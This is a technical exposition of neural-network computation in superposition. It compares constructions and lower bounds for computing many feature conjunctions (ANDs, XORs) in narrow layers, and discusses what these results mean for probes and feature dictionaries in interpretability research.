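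For fixed s, each neuron again adds up about m/√d features. As before, keeping the total error at a neuron below 1/3 requires the error in each incoming feature to be below about d^(1/4)/√m. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms, this tolerance is 0.1 for 10,000 features and 0.01 for a million. The layer's own output still has an error of about 0.01 after rounding, so a million features is roughly the limit. This is why Lemma 7 requires m to be at most about d^1.5, and why the width in the abstract is m^(2/3).

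The construction in Theorem 8 alternates AND layers with rounding layers. For a circuit with m gates in each of L layers, where L is at most polynomial in m, it gives a network of depth 2L and width of order m^(2/3)s², up to logarithmic factors. The network is correct on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which the circuit stays sparse. The circuit can also use other gates, such as OR, because x OR y equals x + y − (x AND y).

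The sparsity condition allows at most s gates in any layer to output 1. This excludes a layer that negates many rare features, because nearly all of the negations would be true. It also excludes computing every pairwise AND layer after layer, so a deep network can keep only some of the conjunctions. Four active features would make 6 ANDs true in the first layer, 15 in the second and 105 in the third.

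The published proof of Theorem 8 is a three-sentence sketch that doesn't track the errors from the AND layer into the rounding layer or derive the factor s². At the stated width, the tolerated error and the remaining error are of the same order, so the result depends on logarithmic factors that the sketch omits. The result is plausible but still needs a full proof.

If trained networks correct errors in this way, changes to their activations should have little effect on the output until they are large enough to push a sum past a rounding threshold. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel that found plateaus of this kind around activation vectors in GPT-2 small, and call them weak evidence for error correction. The plateaus could have other causes, and they would not show whether the network computes conjunctions.

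### Dedicated neurons for a chosen list of ANDs

A real layer doesn't need the ANDs of most pairs of features. A network with a million features might need only a few million ANDs. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, therefore fix a list of m' ANDs in advance and arrange the neurons to compute them. They keep the inputs, neurons and outputs in superposition, and begin with the case where at most two inputs are active.

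Each AND on the list is assigned a small random set of neurons, its code, and both of its inputs connect to every neuron in the set with weight 1. With a bias of −1, each of these neurons computes the AND. Codes may overlap, so one neuron can serve many ANDs. Adler and Shavit call the set an output channel. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call the general scheme feature channel coding.

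In the universal construction, by contrast, the random codes belong to the inputs. Adler and Shavit call these codes input channels. "A AND B" is computed on whichever neurons the codes for A and B share, whether or not the network uses that AND.

A layer with four ANDs and six neurons shows how output channels work. To keep it simple, let each input have its own coordinate.

| AND | Code |
|---|---|
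| A AND B | neurons 1, 2, 3 |
| A AND C | neurons 1, 4, 5 |
| D AND E | neurons 2, 4, 6 |
| F AND G | neurons 3, 5, 6 |

Any two codes share exactly one neuron. Input A feeds two ANDs, so it connects to neurons 1 to 5, while every other input connects to three neurons. The next layer reads each AND by averaging over the neurons in its code.

| Active inputs | Neurons that output 1 | A AND B | A AND C | D AND E | F AND G |
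|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| D and E | 2, 4, 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A and D | 2, 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the first three rows, a threshold at 0.5 gives the right answer for every AND. In the last row, "D AND E" reads 0.67 although E is absent, because A connects to five of the six neurons and so overlaps heavily with any other input.

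Using six neurons to compute four ANDs saves nothing, but as the layer grows, the number of possible codes soon exceeds the number of neurons. For example, nine neurons allow twelve three-neuron codes, with no two codes sharing more than one neuron. In larger layers, random codes work almost as well as carefully chosen ones.

### From one compressed layer to the next

The full construction must take compressed inputs and produce compressed outputs. Each feature in the incoming activations already has a random code of about log m' neurons. The layer then does the following.

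1. It estimates each input by averaging over that input's code. The estimate is at least 1 for an active input and about 1/log m' or less for an inactive one.
2. It adds each estimate to the neurons of every AND that the input feeds, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU.
3. It averages over the code of each AND.
4. It writes each average onto a fresh random code of about log m' neurons, ready for the next layer.
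5. It applies a threshold to every neuron, which turns values up to 1/4 into exactly 0 and values from 3/4 upward into exactly 1.

The first two steps, estimating and routing, pass through a list of m estimates, and the next two, averaging and re-encoding, pass through a list of m' averages. Both lists are longer than the layer is wide, but neither exists in the finished network. Both steps in each pair are linear, so Adler and Shavit multiply their matrices in advance into a single d × d matrix.

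The threshold has to come last for the same reason. A ReLU acts on neurons, so it can clean the d neurons onto which the layer writes the m' averages, but not the separate averages themselves. Two rounds of ReLUs are enough. The first computes y = ReLU(x − 1/4), and the second computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

Because the outputs are exactly 0 or 1, errors don't accumulate, and any number of these layers can follow one another. The random draw of codes can fail, but Adler and Shavit test the layer on every pair of inputs and draw again if any result is wrong. A working layer needs longer codes than the six-neuron layer has. That layer would fail this test even without input A, because some neurons would receive two stray averages of 0.33, and their sum lies between the two thresholds.

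### Why the number of ANDs per input matters

Input A caused trouble in the example because it feeds more than one AND. Adler and Shavit define the feature influence of an input as the number of outputs that can change when it is flipped, for some setting of the other inputs. When every output is an AND, this is the number of ANDs that contain the input. They call an input light if its influence is at most the fourth root of m', and heavy otherwise.

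If the list has a million ANDs, each code has about 14 neurons (the natural logarithm of a million), and we can take the width to be √m' log m', or about 14,000. The limit between light and heavy is about 32. An input that feeds 32 ANDs connects to about 450 neurons, and two such inputs share about 14 neurons by chance, as many as one code contains. If they fed 320 ANDs each, they would share more than 1,000. Every shared neuron would output 1 whenever both inputs were active, even if their AND was not on the list. Adler and Shavit therefore use separate neurons for each of three kinds of AND.

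If both inputs are light, the AND gets an output channel, as described above. Adler and Shavit think this case covers most real-world situations.

If both inputs are heavy, the construction uses input channels. As in the random-subset construction, each heavy input connects to a random fraction m'^(−1/4) of the neurons, here about 3% or 440 neurons, regardless of which ANDs it feeds. Any two heavy inputs share about 14 neurons, and the layer reads their AND from those. This works because there are few heavy inputs. A million ANDs have two million input slots, and each heavy input fills at least 32 of them, so there are at most about 63,000 heavy inputs.

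If one input is light and the other heavy, the heavy input keeps its own random code, and the light input connects to a random 3% of the neurons in that code. The pair again shares about 14 neurons. This fails when the heavy input feeds more than √m' ANDs, or 1,000 here, because too many light inputs then share one code. Adler and Shavit give these very heavy inputs separate neurons in the incoming activations and connect each input to a constant fraction of the neurons that handle their ANDs. If two of these inputs are active together, so many neurons fire that every read-off in the block would be wrong, so an extra neuron detects this and switches off the block. If the AND of those two inputs is on the list, the neurons for heavy pairs compute it.

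### Where the width comes from

The width follows from how false signals spread through the layer. In the hardest case for output channels, two unrelated light inputs are active and each feeds m'^(1/4) ANDs.

- By chance, the two inputs share about √m'·(log m')²/d neurons, and these fire falsely.
- Each of those neurons belongs to the codes of m'·log m'/d ANDs, and raises each of their averages by 1/log m'.
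- The layer writes each average onto log m' of its d neurons.

Multiplying these quantities gives the stray signal at a typical output neuron:

(√m'·log m' / d)³.

At d = √m' log m' this equals 1, which would obscure the outputs. Doubling the width reduces it to 1/8, which the threshold removes. Errors in the input estimates add more noise, which also shrinks as the layer widens. A constant multiple of √m' log m' neurons is therefore enough, and the proofs give the same width for heavy and mixed pairs. This width is close to the best possible, since Adler and Shavit prove a lower bound of order √(m' log m') for networks of this form.

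For a million ANDs, √m' log m' is about 14,000, which is about 70 times fewer neurons than using one per AND. The theorem does not specify the constant factor, so the actual saving could be much smaller.

### More than two active inputs

If only two inputs can be active at once, at most one AND on the list can be true, so a second layer of ANDs would always output zeros. Stacking AND layers is useful only if more inputs can be active.

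Adler and Shavit extend the construction by making many copies of the layer and assigning each input to a random half of them. With three active inputs, each pair must appear in some copy without the third. Each copy has a detector that sets the copy's outputs to zero when three of its inputs are active, and the network then combines the outputs of all copies. For s active inputs, this multiplies the width by a factor of order s·2^s·log m. The factor s·2^s is 24 for three active inputs and 10,240 for ten. Superposition therefore saves neurons only when s is at most of order log m'.

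The same extension handles ANDs of many inputs. An eight-way AND takes three stages, with four pairwise ANDs in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Since every stage ends in exact zeros and ones, the errors don't add up as they did when a single layer computed the whole function. However, an eight-way AND can be true only if at least eight inputs are active, so the exponential factor applies here too.

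For a circuit with about as many outputs as inputs, the construction by Hänni and colleagues needs a width of order m^(2/3)s², while Adler and Shavit's output channels need about √m·s·2^s, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million features, √m is ten times smaller than m^(2/3), but 2^s/s exceeds ten from s = 6 onward. By these formulas, output channels at this size need less width only when five or fewer features are active at once. Only one of the two constructions has a detailed proof rather than a sketch.

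### How many neurons one conjunction should occupy

Both papers predict how many neurons a trained network would use for one conjunction if it used their construction. The predictions are easiest to compare for a chosen list of ANDs, which Hänni and colleagues also treat in their appendix. They give each AND about √(d/s) neurons and connect its two inputs to each neuron with random signs. Only the quarter of these neurons with two positive signs help to compute the AND. Adler and Shavit use about log m' neurons for each AND, whether its inputs are light or heavy.

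The difference comes from how each construction handles noise. Averaging over about √d neurons keeps the error near 1/√d without further cleaning. Averaging over log m' neurons leaves an error of about 1/log m', which the threshold has to remove.

The table compares the two predictions with s = 2 and every unknown constant set to 1. In the last column, m' is the number of ANDs at which √m' log m' equals the width.

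| Width d | Neurons per AND, Hänni and colleagues | Neurons per AND, Adler and Shavit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 56 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 177 | 21 |

Given the unknown constants, the two predictions are too close to tell apart at the widths of most current layers, but their growth rates differ clearly. When the width increases a thousandfold, the number of neurons behind one conjunction grows about 32 times under one prediction and slightly more than doubles under the other. A researcher would therefore have to compare networks of several widths, since counting these neurons in a single network would do little to distinguish the predictions. Neither construction concentrates a conjunction in one or two neurons, so Hänni and colleagues expect networks that rely heavily on superposition to have few sparse features confined to a handful of neurons.

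The weights provide a sharper test because they can show whether a layer favours particular pairs of inputs. In the universal layer with 10,000 neurons, every pair shares about 25 neurons, so the weights don't distinguish useful pairs from useless ones. In a layer of 14,000 neurons with output channels, two inputs that feed only the same AND share all 14 neurons of its code, while two unrelated inputs that each feed only one AND share 0.014 neurons on average. Adler and colleagues look for such shared patterns in the weight matrix, without recording activations, and report finding them in small trained networks. The pattern is clearest for inputs that feed few ANDs. For two heavy inputs, Adler and Shavit choose the connections without regard to the list, so the input weights alone would not reveal which of their ANDs the network uses.

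## How many conjunctions a network can compute

The constructions so far show how many neurons are enough to compute a given number of ANDs, but not whether a better layer could use far fewer. Adler and Shavit prove that if a network of width d, with fixed depth and precision, can be set up to compute any ordered list of m' ANDs, then m' = O(d² / log d). The number of ANDs it can compute therefore grows roughly as the square of its width, while the number of features it can store grows exponentially.

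### Storing features is cheap

If each of m features is assigned a random direction whose d entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d, the dot product of a given pair of directions exceeds 1/4 in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−d/32). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so once d reaches 64 ln m, the expected number of pairs that overlap this much is below 1, and some choice of directions has none. With those directions, when at most two features are active, the sum of their directions has a dot product of at most 0.5 with the direction of any absent feature and at least 0.75 with that of any active one, so a threshold between these values recovers every feature exactly.

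With this method, about 885 dimensions store a million features, and twice as many dimensions store a trillion. A layer of 10,000 neurons could store more than 10^67 features.

The required width d grows with the number of active features, s. According to Shi and colleagues, a width of order s² log m / ε² is enough to read every feature linearly to within ε, and Garg and colleagues proved that linear reads cannot avoid the nearly quadratic dependence on s. A decoder that solves for the active features needs a width of only order s log(m/s). With either method, m can grow exponentially with d when s is fixed, and *The Ball and the Box* (2026) finds the same for reads that apply a threshold.

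Storing features takes little capacity because the activations only have to identify the features active on one input. With two active features out of a million, there are about 5 × 10^11 possibilities, which 39 bits can distinguish. The weights of a layer that computes ANDs have to specify which pairs to combine and where to put each result, which takes much more information. Newgas infers from this gap that networks probably face strong pressure to compress their computation into as few neurons as possible.

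### Counting the lists

Adler and Shavit consider one fixed architecture whose behaviour depends on a string of parameters. For a chosen ordered list of m' input pairs, the parameters must make the network output the AND of the i-th pair in position i. The order matters because whatever reads the outputs needs a particular result in each position.

Three ANDs can be assigned to three outputs in six ways. For example, when A and B are active, the network may have to turn on output 1, 2 or 3, depending on the assignment. Each assignment needs its own parameter string, because the same architecture with the same parameters always gives the same outputs for a given input.

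In general there are m'! orderings, and k bits can distinguish at most 2^k of them. The parameters must therefore hold about

log₂(m'!) ≈ m'(log₂ m' − 1.44)

bits. For a million ANDs this is 18.5 bits per AND, or 1.85 × 10^7 bits in total. A d × d matrix with one bit per weight holds d² bits, so it needs at least 4,300 rows and columns.

The argument doesn't fix the bits for any particular ordering, since a lucky one may have a short description. Such luck is rare: fewer than one ordering in a thousand can have a string more than ten bits shorter than log₂(m'!). (The published theorem claims the full number of bits for almost all functions, which is too strong by a few bits.)

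The figure of 4,300 neurons depends on the number of bits per weight. With 16 bits per weight, two matrices could store the same list at a width of 760. With unlimited precision, the digits of a single weight could encode the whole list, and with more layers, each layer could be narrower. The limit on neurons therefore assumes fixed depth and precision. The limit on bits holds without these assumptions, for any activation function and any pattern of connections. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes.

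Their own construction comes close to the limit. Ignoring constants, it needs about 14,000 neurons to compute a million ANDs, which is roughly three times the one-bit figure, and the ratio grows only as √log m'.

The argument relies on ordering, but choosing which pairs to combine can take just as many bits. If the network may put its results in any order, picking a million pairs from the 500 billion that a million inputs allow still takes about 2.0 × 10^7 bits. With only 2,000 inputs, a million pairs is half of all possible pairs, and the choice takes 2.0 × 10^6 bits. If the list contains every pair, the choice takes no bits.

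### Networks that make mistakes

Trained networks get some inputs wrong, so a limit that applied only to perfect networks would be of little use. Random mistakes don't change the limit, because running the network repeatedly and taking the majority answer removes them. Mistakes that recur on the same inputs can reduce the number of bits needed. If two lists differ on a single input, the same parameter string can work for both when an error on that input is acceptable.

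Adler and Shavit therefore count only a set of widely differing orderings. If the network may get a fraction δ < 1/2 of the inputs wrong, any two orderings in the set must disagree on more than a fraction 2δ of the inputs, as in an error-correcting code. The parameter string determines the network's answer on every input. Those answers differ from the intended ordering on at most a fraction δ of the inputs, and from every other ordering in the set on more than δ. The closest ordering is thus the intended one, so each ordering in the set needs a different parameter string.

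A set of this kind can contain at least ((1 − 2δ)m')! orderings. For a million ANDs, allowing the network to be wrong on 10% of inputs lowers the requirement from 18.5 to 14.5 million bits, or from 4,300 to about 3,800 neurons at one bit per weight. At a 40% error rate, the network still needs 3.2 million bits, or 1,800 neurons.

These percentages refer to a special set of m' inputs, each of which activates one pair on the list. The restriction is necessary because, with a million inputs and a million ANDs, only one in 500,000 pairs of active inputs makes any AND true. A network that always outputs zero is therefore right on 99.9998% of all pairs. Any test on rare conjunctions has the same problem, since a network can have high overall accuracy without computing any of them.

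The definition is also strict in that an input counts as wrong if even one of the m' outputs is wrong. A layer in superposition might turn on the right output along with a few wrong ones. The counting argument extends to this case. If up to ten outputs may turn on, including the right one, each parameter string is compatible with at most 10^m' orderings. For a million ANDs, this lowers the number of bits required by 3.3 million, to 15.2 million.

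### Why universal AND escapes the limit

The random-subset construction seems to exceed this limit. With a hundred million inputs, 12 million neurons were enough to represent all 5 × 10^15 pairwise ANDs. Specifying an arbitrary ordering of that many ANDs takes about 2.5 × 10^17 bits, but the layer has only 1.2 × 10^15 weights, each 0 or 1.

Adler and Shavit note that the earlier construction has an easier task because it keeps its inputs and outputs uncompressed. That can't be the full explanation, since they also state that their bit count holds whether or not inputs and outputs are in superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that U-AND is one fixed function, whereas the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list someone might choose.

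The universal layer's connections are random and favour no particular ANDs, so a short program and a random seed could specify all the connections. The weights that read the layer select the ANDs. Picking an ordered list of a million ANDs out of 5 × 10^15 takes 52 bits per AND, or 52 million bits in total, which the read-off weights have to store.

This limits how many ANDs a single later layer can select from a universal layer. If the later layer also has d neurons, it reads the universal layer through a d × d matrix. At fixed precision, that matrix can select an arbitrary list of at most about d² / log d ANDs, far fewer than the universal layer makes available.

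### Comparing the published widths

The table gives each width up to a constant factor. The widths from Hänni and colleagues also leave out logarithmic factors, except in the first U-AND row.

| Task | Source | Active inputs | Error model | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store m features | Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma | Fixed s | Every feature readable to a fixed tolerance | log m |
| U-AND, one coordinate per input | Hänni and colleagues | Fixed s | Every read-off within ε on every admissible input | log⁸ m / ε² |
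| U-AND, superposed inputs | Hänni and colleagues | Fixed s | Same | √m / ε² as stated; m^(2/3) is safer for averaged read-offs |
| U-AND, random Gaussian weights | Hänni and colleagues | Fixed s | Same, for nearly every draw of the weights | 1/ε² |
| Circuit with m gates per layer | Hänni and colleagues | At most s gates true in any layer | Within ε on all but a negligible fraction of inputs; proof only sketched | m^(2/3) s² |
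| Any ordered list of m' ANDs, sufficient width | Adler and Shavit | At most 2 | Exact after a threshold | √m' log m' |
| Any ordered list of m' ANDs, necessary width | Adler and Shavit | 2 | May fail on any fixed fraction below 1/2 of the listed pairs | √(m' log m') |
| Any unordered set of m' ANDs, up to half of all pairs, necessary width | Adler and Shavit | 2 | May fail on a fixed fraction below 1/8 of a chosen set of 2m' pairs | √m' |

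The necessary widths are for fixed depth and precision. In the U-AND rows, m' is about m²/2, so a width of √m is only about the fourth root of m'.

A second discrepancy concerns chosen lists with about as many outputs as inputs, for which the circuits of Hänni and colleagues handle about d^1.5 features per layer and those of Adler and Shavit handle nearly d². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes that Adler and Shavit get this capacity by thresholding after each stage. Shi and colleagues object to a simple version of that explanation because thresholding makes any read-off with an error below 1/2 exact, so exactness alone cannot distinguish the two results.

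The number of neurons that each feature occupies explains the difference. If each feature has a code of q neurons with random signs, a neuron combines about mq/d features. The interference between two features stays near 1/√d whatever the value of q, so the earlier estimate of the error at a neuron becomes

√(mq/d) × 1/√d = √(mq) / d.

The error stays small as long as m is well below d²/q, where q is the number of neurons in each code. Hänni and colleagues use codes of about √d neurons, which gives a capacity of about d^1.5. Codes of about log m neurons would give d² / log m. Adler and Shavit use codes of that length but without signs, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling, which lowers the capacity by another factor of log m. Thresholding raises the capacity indirectly, by making such short codes usable.

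### What sparsity contributes

The lower bounds on width hold even when only two inputs are ever active. Also allowing denser inputs can't reduce these bounds, because the network must still handle the sparse ones. The constructions, however, rely on sparsity both to store their inputs and to compute with them.

If any combination of a million features can be active, the activations must distinguish 2^1,000,000 cases. That takes a million bits, or 62,500 neurons at 16 bits each. If only two features are active, 39 bits are enough.

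Giving every input its own coordinate removes the storage problem, but computing many ANDs probably remains difficult. The evidence comes from the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which concerns deciding whether, among n lists of zeros and ones, some two never have a 1 in the same position. Each list has a length proportional to log n. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps, and the conjecture holds that no algorithm is substantially faster for every such length. Two lists pass the test exactly when the AND at every position is 0, so computing many ANDs with unexpectedly few neurons could speed up the search. Adler and Shavit, who credit Ryan Williams with the observation, report that a single layer with o(m' / log m') neurons that computed m' ANDs on arbitrary inputs would refute the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, then without sparsity a single layer can hardly reduce the number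 of neurons below one per AND by more than a logarithmic factor. The conjecture is unproven, and the result applies only to single layers.

The published results leave a wide gap when more than two inputs are active. Adler and Shavit's lower bound doesn't grow with the number of active inputs, s, but the width of their construction grows exponentially with it. The circuits of Hänni and colleagues avoid this exponential growth, so it may come from Adler and Shavit's method of handling extra active inputs rather than from the task.

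A network could also use sparsity by memorising the right answer for every admissible input. Adler and Shavit estimate that this would need about m² bits for m inputs even when only two are active, or 10^12 bits for a million inputs. Their construction is much smaller because it stores the rule for each AND once instead of the outputs for every pair of inputs.

### From a family of functions to one trained network

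The limit applies to the whole set of functions an architecture can compute with different parameters, but a trained language model computes only one of them. Adler and Shavit suggest relating the limit to trained models by considering models trained on different shuffles of a text of r words. If every two sufficiently different shuffles produced models that disagree on many inputs, the architecture would need about r log r bits of parameters. They leave this to future work.

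The premise must fail for large enough texts. Distinguishing all the orderings of a trillion words takes about 3.8 × 10^13 bits, which is more than a trillion 16-bit weights can hold, so many different shuffles would have to produce the same model.

A single function can also be much simpler than a typical member of its family. Suppose a network combines each of 10,000 words with each of 10,000 contexts, making 100 million conjunctions. An arbitrary ordered list of that length would take about 2.5 × 10^9 bits, but the rule "every word with every context" is short, and a universal layer can implement it. If the conjunctions in language mostly form regular patterns like this, a trained network could compute many more than the limit for arbitrary lists.

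### What a count says about a dictionary

Adler and Shavit mention a dictionary of about twelve million interpretable features that Anthropic researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers thought it quite likely that this was still orders of magnitude short of the full set. To see whether twelve million features would strain a network's capacity, suppose they were all ANDs from an arbitrary list. Specifying them would take about 2.6 × 10^8 bits, which two matrices with 16 bits per weight could hold at a width of about 2,900.

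Even a narrower layer could hold this many features, because earlier layers may have computed some of them and passed them on, and storing them takes little capacity. The limit therefore depends on all the weights up to that layer. A billion 16-bit weights could specify an arbitrary list of about 580 million ANDs. A dictionary of a few million latents is usually far below the limit, so its size is no reason to dismiss its conjunctions as artifacts.

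A count of conjunctive latents far above the limit shows that the architecture could not have learned every possible list of conjunctions of that length. The network might still compute the particular list in the dictionary, which could be as regular as the grid of words and contexts. The count also can't identify which latents are false, if any are.

A count of conjunctive latents that falls below the limit is no evidence that any of them is genuine, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size before training it. Hänni and colleagues recommend dictionaries whose size grows as the square of the width d, because they estimate that a network can store and compute with about d² features, or 16.8 million for a layer of 4,096 neurons. Shi and colleagues caution that this estimate is informal and not a theorem. Even if it is right, it only suggests how many latents a complete dictionary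 might need. A model that only adds "red" and "circle" has the same width and number of weights as one that also computes their AND, so the estimate is the same for both, and the red-circle latent could appear in a dictionary of either.

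## Conjunctions that can be read although the network never learned them

A linear probe can detect "red AND circle" accurately even if the network never learned the conjunction. A layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of sparse features linearly readable. And if the activations are only a sum of the two features, a probe with a threshold can compute the AND itself.

### Every pairwise AND in a random layer

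Theorem 3 of Hänni and colleagues concerns a randomly initialized ReLU layer. Each of the d neurons receives all m inputs, with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, and every bias is zero. For any fixed s, if the width d is of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, nearly every draw of the weights gives an ε-linear representation of all pairwise ANDs.

The read-off for "A AND B" uses only the signs of each neuron's weights from A and B. A neuron's read-off weight is positive if the two signs match and negative, with the same magnitude, if they differ. An example with four neurons, one for each combination of signs, shows why this works.

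| Weights from A and B | Read-off weight | Output, A only | Output, B only | Output, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | −1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | +1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read-off | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When only A is active, two neurons fire and their read-off weights cancel. When both inputs are active, only the first neuron fires, so nothing cancels its output. Without the ReLU, the last neuron would output −2 in that case and the read-off would be 0.

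In a larger layer, the other active inputs add a random amount z to each neuron. If w₁ and w₂ are a neuron's weights from A and B, its contribution to the read-off is proportional to

sign(w₁) · sign(w₂) · ReLU(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + z).

If A is absent, x₁ is 0 and w₁ affects the result only through its sign, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average contribution is zero. The same holds if B is absent. If both are present, the average is positive, and dividing by it makes the read-off average 1.

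To complete the proof, Hänni and colleagues bound the deviation from these averages with Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms is likely to be from its mean. Over d neurons, the deviation is of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The probability of a larger deviation shrinks faster than any power of m, so for fixed s the bound holds for all pairs and all inputs at once.

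In a layer of 10,000 neurons with exactly three active inputs and weights of standard deviation 1, the average contribution per neuron is 0.169 when A and B are both present. Random variation in the average over all neurons is about 0.012, so the typical error of the read-off is 0.012/0.169, or about 0.07. This is about the same as the error for random subsets at the same width, although nobody designed these neurons to act as AND gates. The largest error is again much higher than the typical one. With a thousand inputs, a normal approximation gives a maximum of about 0.6 over all pairs and inputs, and reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 300,000 neurons.

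As inputs become denser, the average contribution falls as 1/√s and the noise grows as √s, so the error grows in proportion to s. With 20 active inputs, the layer of 10,000 neurons has a typical error of about 0.55, which makes the read-off useless.

The scale of the read-off also depends on the number of active inputs. If only A and B are active, the average contribution is 0.234, compared with 0.169 for three active inputs, so a read-off scaled for three returns about 1.4 instead of 1. The short statement of Theorem 3 allows any number of active inputs up to s, but the detailed version in the appendix assumes that all activation vectors have nearly the same length. To remove this assumption, Hänni and colleagues add two layers that bring every input to a common length.

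Corollary 4 extends the result to inputs in superposition. The layer receives d activations that represent m features along nearly perpendicular directions vₖ, where m can be any fixed power of d. A neuron with random weight vector w responds to feature k with an effective weight w·vₖ. These effective weights are still normally distributed and nearly independent, so the same read-off works, and the error is still of order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. The activation vector contains only the directions of active features, and each neuron takes a single dot product with it, rather than adding up the errors of many separate estimates as a neuron in the random-subset layer does.

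This layer also has a large interaction term for every pair. When no other inputs are active, the interaction term for A and B is zero at each neuron whose two weights have the same sign. Where the signs differ, it is minus the smaller of the two weights' absolute values. For normally distributed weights, the term is about 60% as long as the layer's response to A alone, and most of it lies outside the span of the responses to A and to B. A researcher measuring an untrained layer would therefore find the interaction term that a conjunctive feature requires, whichever pair they chose.

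Hänni and colleagues present the theorem as evidence that networks could learn to use many ANDs from a standard initialisation. The conjunctions are already there, so a later layer would only have to learn to read them. A network could therefore come to depend on a conjunction even though training never changed the weights that produce it.

### Arbitrary XORs in language models

The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. It equals

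A + B − 2(A AND B),

so a layer that linearly represents A, B and their AND also linearly represents their XOR. In the random layer, the read-off for A alone weights each neuron by the sign of its weight from A. Combining the three read-offs in the four-neuron example gives weights of 0, 1, 1 and −2, which return 1 for A only, 1 for B only and 0 for both.

XOR is a more demanding test than AND because, when activations are purely additive, no hyperplane can separate inputs with exactly one of the two features from inputs with both or neither. If the four combinations are equally common and nothing else in the input depends on them, a linear classifier on such activations gets at most 75% of XOR cases right, and a higher score requires an interaction term.

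In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) tested a claim by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that a language model that linearly represents two features also linearly represents their XOR, even when it has no obvious reason to use the XOR. The experiments supported the claim, although Marks had found it so implausible that he ran them to refute it.

In the discussion that followed, people explained the XORs either as useful to the model or as accidents. Some XORs clearly are useful. If "yes" or "no" is appended to a question, the result is true when the appended answer matches the right one, which is an XOR up to negation. Truth in such contrast pairs is an example from the replies to Marks. Usefulness is a weaker explanation for arbitrary pairs of features, such as the topic of a text and an unrelated detail of its format.

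Marks's post also gives a counting argument against the idea that models dedicate capacity to XORs. N features have about 2^N XORs of all sizes, far too many for a network to store one by one. Fourteen features already have 16,384, counting the empty one, and these are all linearly independent, so a layer of 10,000 neurons cannot represent them all exactly. The XORs of pairs may instead be by-products of other computations, which take up no capacity of their own.

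One reply suggests that superposition could produce such by-products because a neuron that helps compute both A and B will be closer to saturation when B is active. The layer's representation of A would then depend somewhat on B, which is an interaction term. A probe can add up many of these small dependences across the layer, even if none is large enough to matter at any single neuron.

A probe may also detect a combination of two properties by using other features that the model has learned because they are useful. Suppose that texts with exactly one of the two properties tend to come from particular websites. A probe could then combine features for those websites into a fairly accurate detector of the XOR, although no neuron combines the two properties. Using equal numbers of texts for each of the four combinations does not remove this problem if the texts also differ in other ways.

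Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain Marks's finding, since a random layer makes XORs readable even if the network has no use for them. The theorem shows only that this explanation is possible, because a language model's weights are no longer random after training and the features that people probe for may not be sparse. One could check this by running the same probes on a copy of the model with new random weights. If the probes did equally well there, training would not be needed to explain the XORs. If they did much worse, random mixing alone could not explain the result, though interference between learned computations still could.

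Readable XORs and ANDs also make it harder to interpret probes for single features. If B is absent from every training example, A and "A XOR B" have the same value on all of them. A probe trained for A could learn the XOR instead and give reversed answers on examples where B is present. If B is present in every training example, a probe for A could learn "A AND B". A probe is less likely to learn the combination if the activations vary more along the direction for A than along the direction for the combination.

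### A threshold unit that reads two stored features

A probe for AND can also succeed when there is no interaction term. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate how many dimensions this takes. In their model, m features have random Gaussian directions of length about 1 in d dimensions. On each input, s randomly chosen features are active, and the stored vector is the sum of their directions, so it contains no component for any conjunction.

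To read "A AND B", a threshold unit takes the dot product of the stored vector with each of the two directions, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a bias θ. Without noise the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious bias is 3/2. Li and colleagues give every pair its own unit and count only the dimensions of the stored vector. This saves no neurons, so only the inputs are in superposition in the sense used so far, although Li and colleagues describe it as computation in superposition.

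The other active features add noise to each dot product, with a standard deviation of about √(s/d). The required width depends on how rarely the units must fail. Li and colleagues compare requiring the expected number of wrong outputs to go to zero with requiring the probability that every output is right to approach 1. The table gives the resulting width thresholds for large s, with the width needed to recover single features for comparison.

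| Task and bias | Criterion | m far above every power of s | m = s⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, bias 3/2 | Expected number of errors goes to 0 | 16 s log m | 80 s log s |
| AND, bias 3/2 | All outputs right with probability near 1 | 8 s log m | 72 s log s |
| AND, best bias | Expected number of errors goes to 0 | 4 s log m | 53 s log s |
| AND, best bias | All outputs right with probability near 1 | 2 s log m | 50 s log s |
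| Single features, best bias | Either | 2 s log m | 18 s log s |

The figures come from the largest noise among many dot products. Among s active features, the largest is about √(2 log s) standard deviations, and among the inactive ones it is about √(2 log m). The hardest pairs to reject have one active and one inactive member. With a bias of 3/2, such a pair fails if its combined noise exceeds 1/2. All pairs are therefore safe if

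√(s/d) · (√(2 log s) + √(2 log m)) < 1/2.

Solving for d gives 8 s log m when log s is negligible beside log m.

The expected number of errors is a sum over the roughly sm mixed pairs. The combined noise in a pair has variance 2s/d, so it exceeds the limit with probability about exp(−d/(16s)). The expected number of errors is then about sm·exp(−d/(16s)), which goes to zero only when d exceeds 16 s log m. The two criteria differ because pairs share features. An active feature with an unusually large dot product can cause errors in a great many pairs at once, so a few bad inputs account for most of the expected errors.

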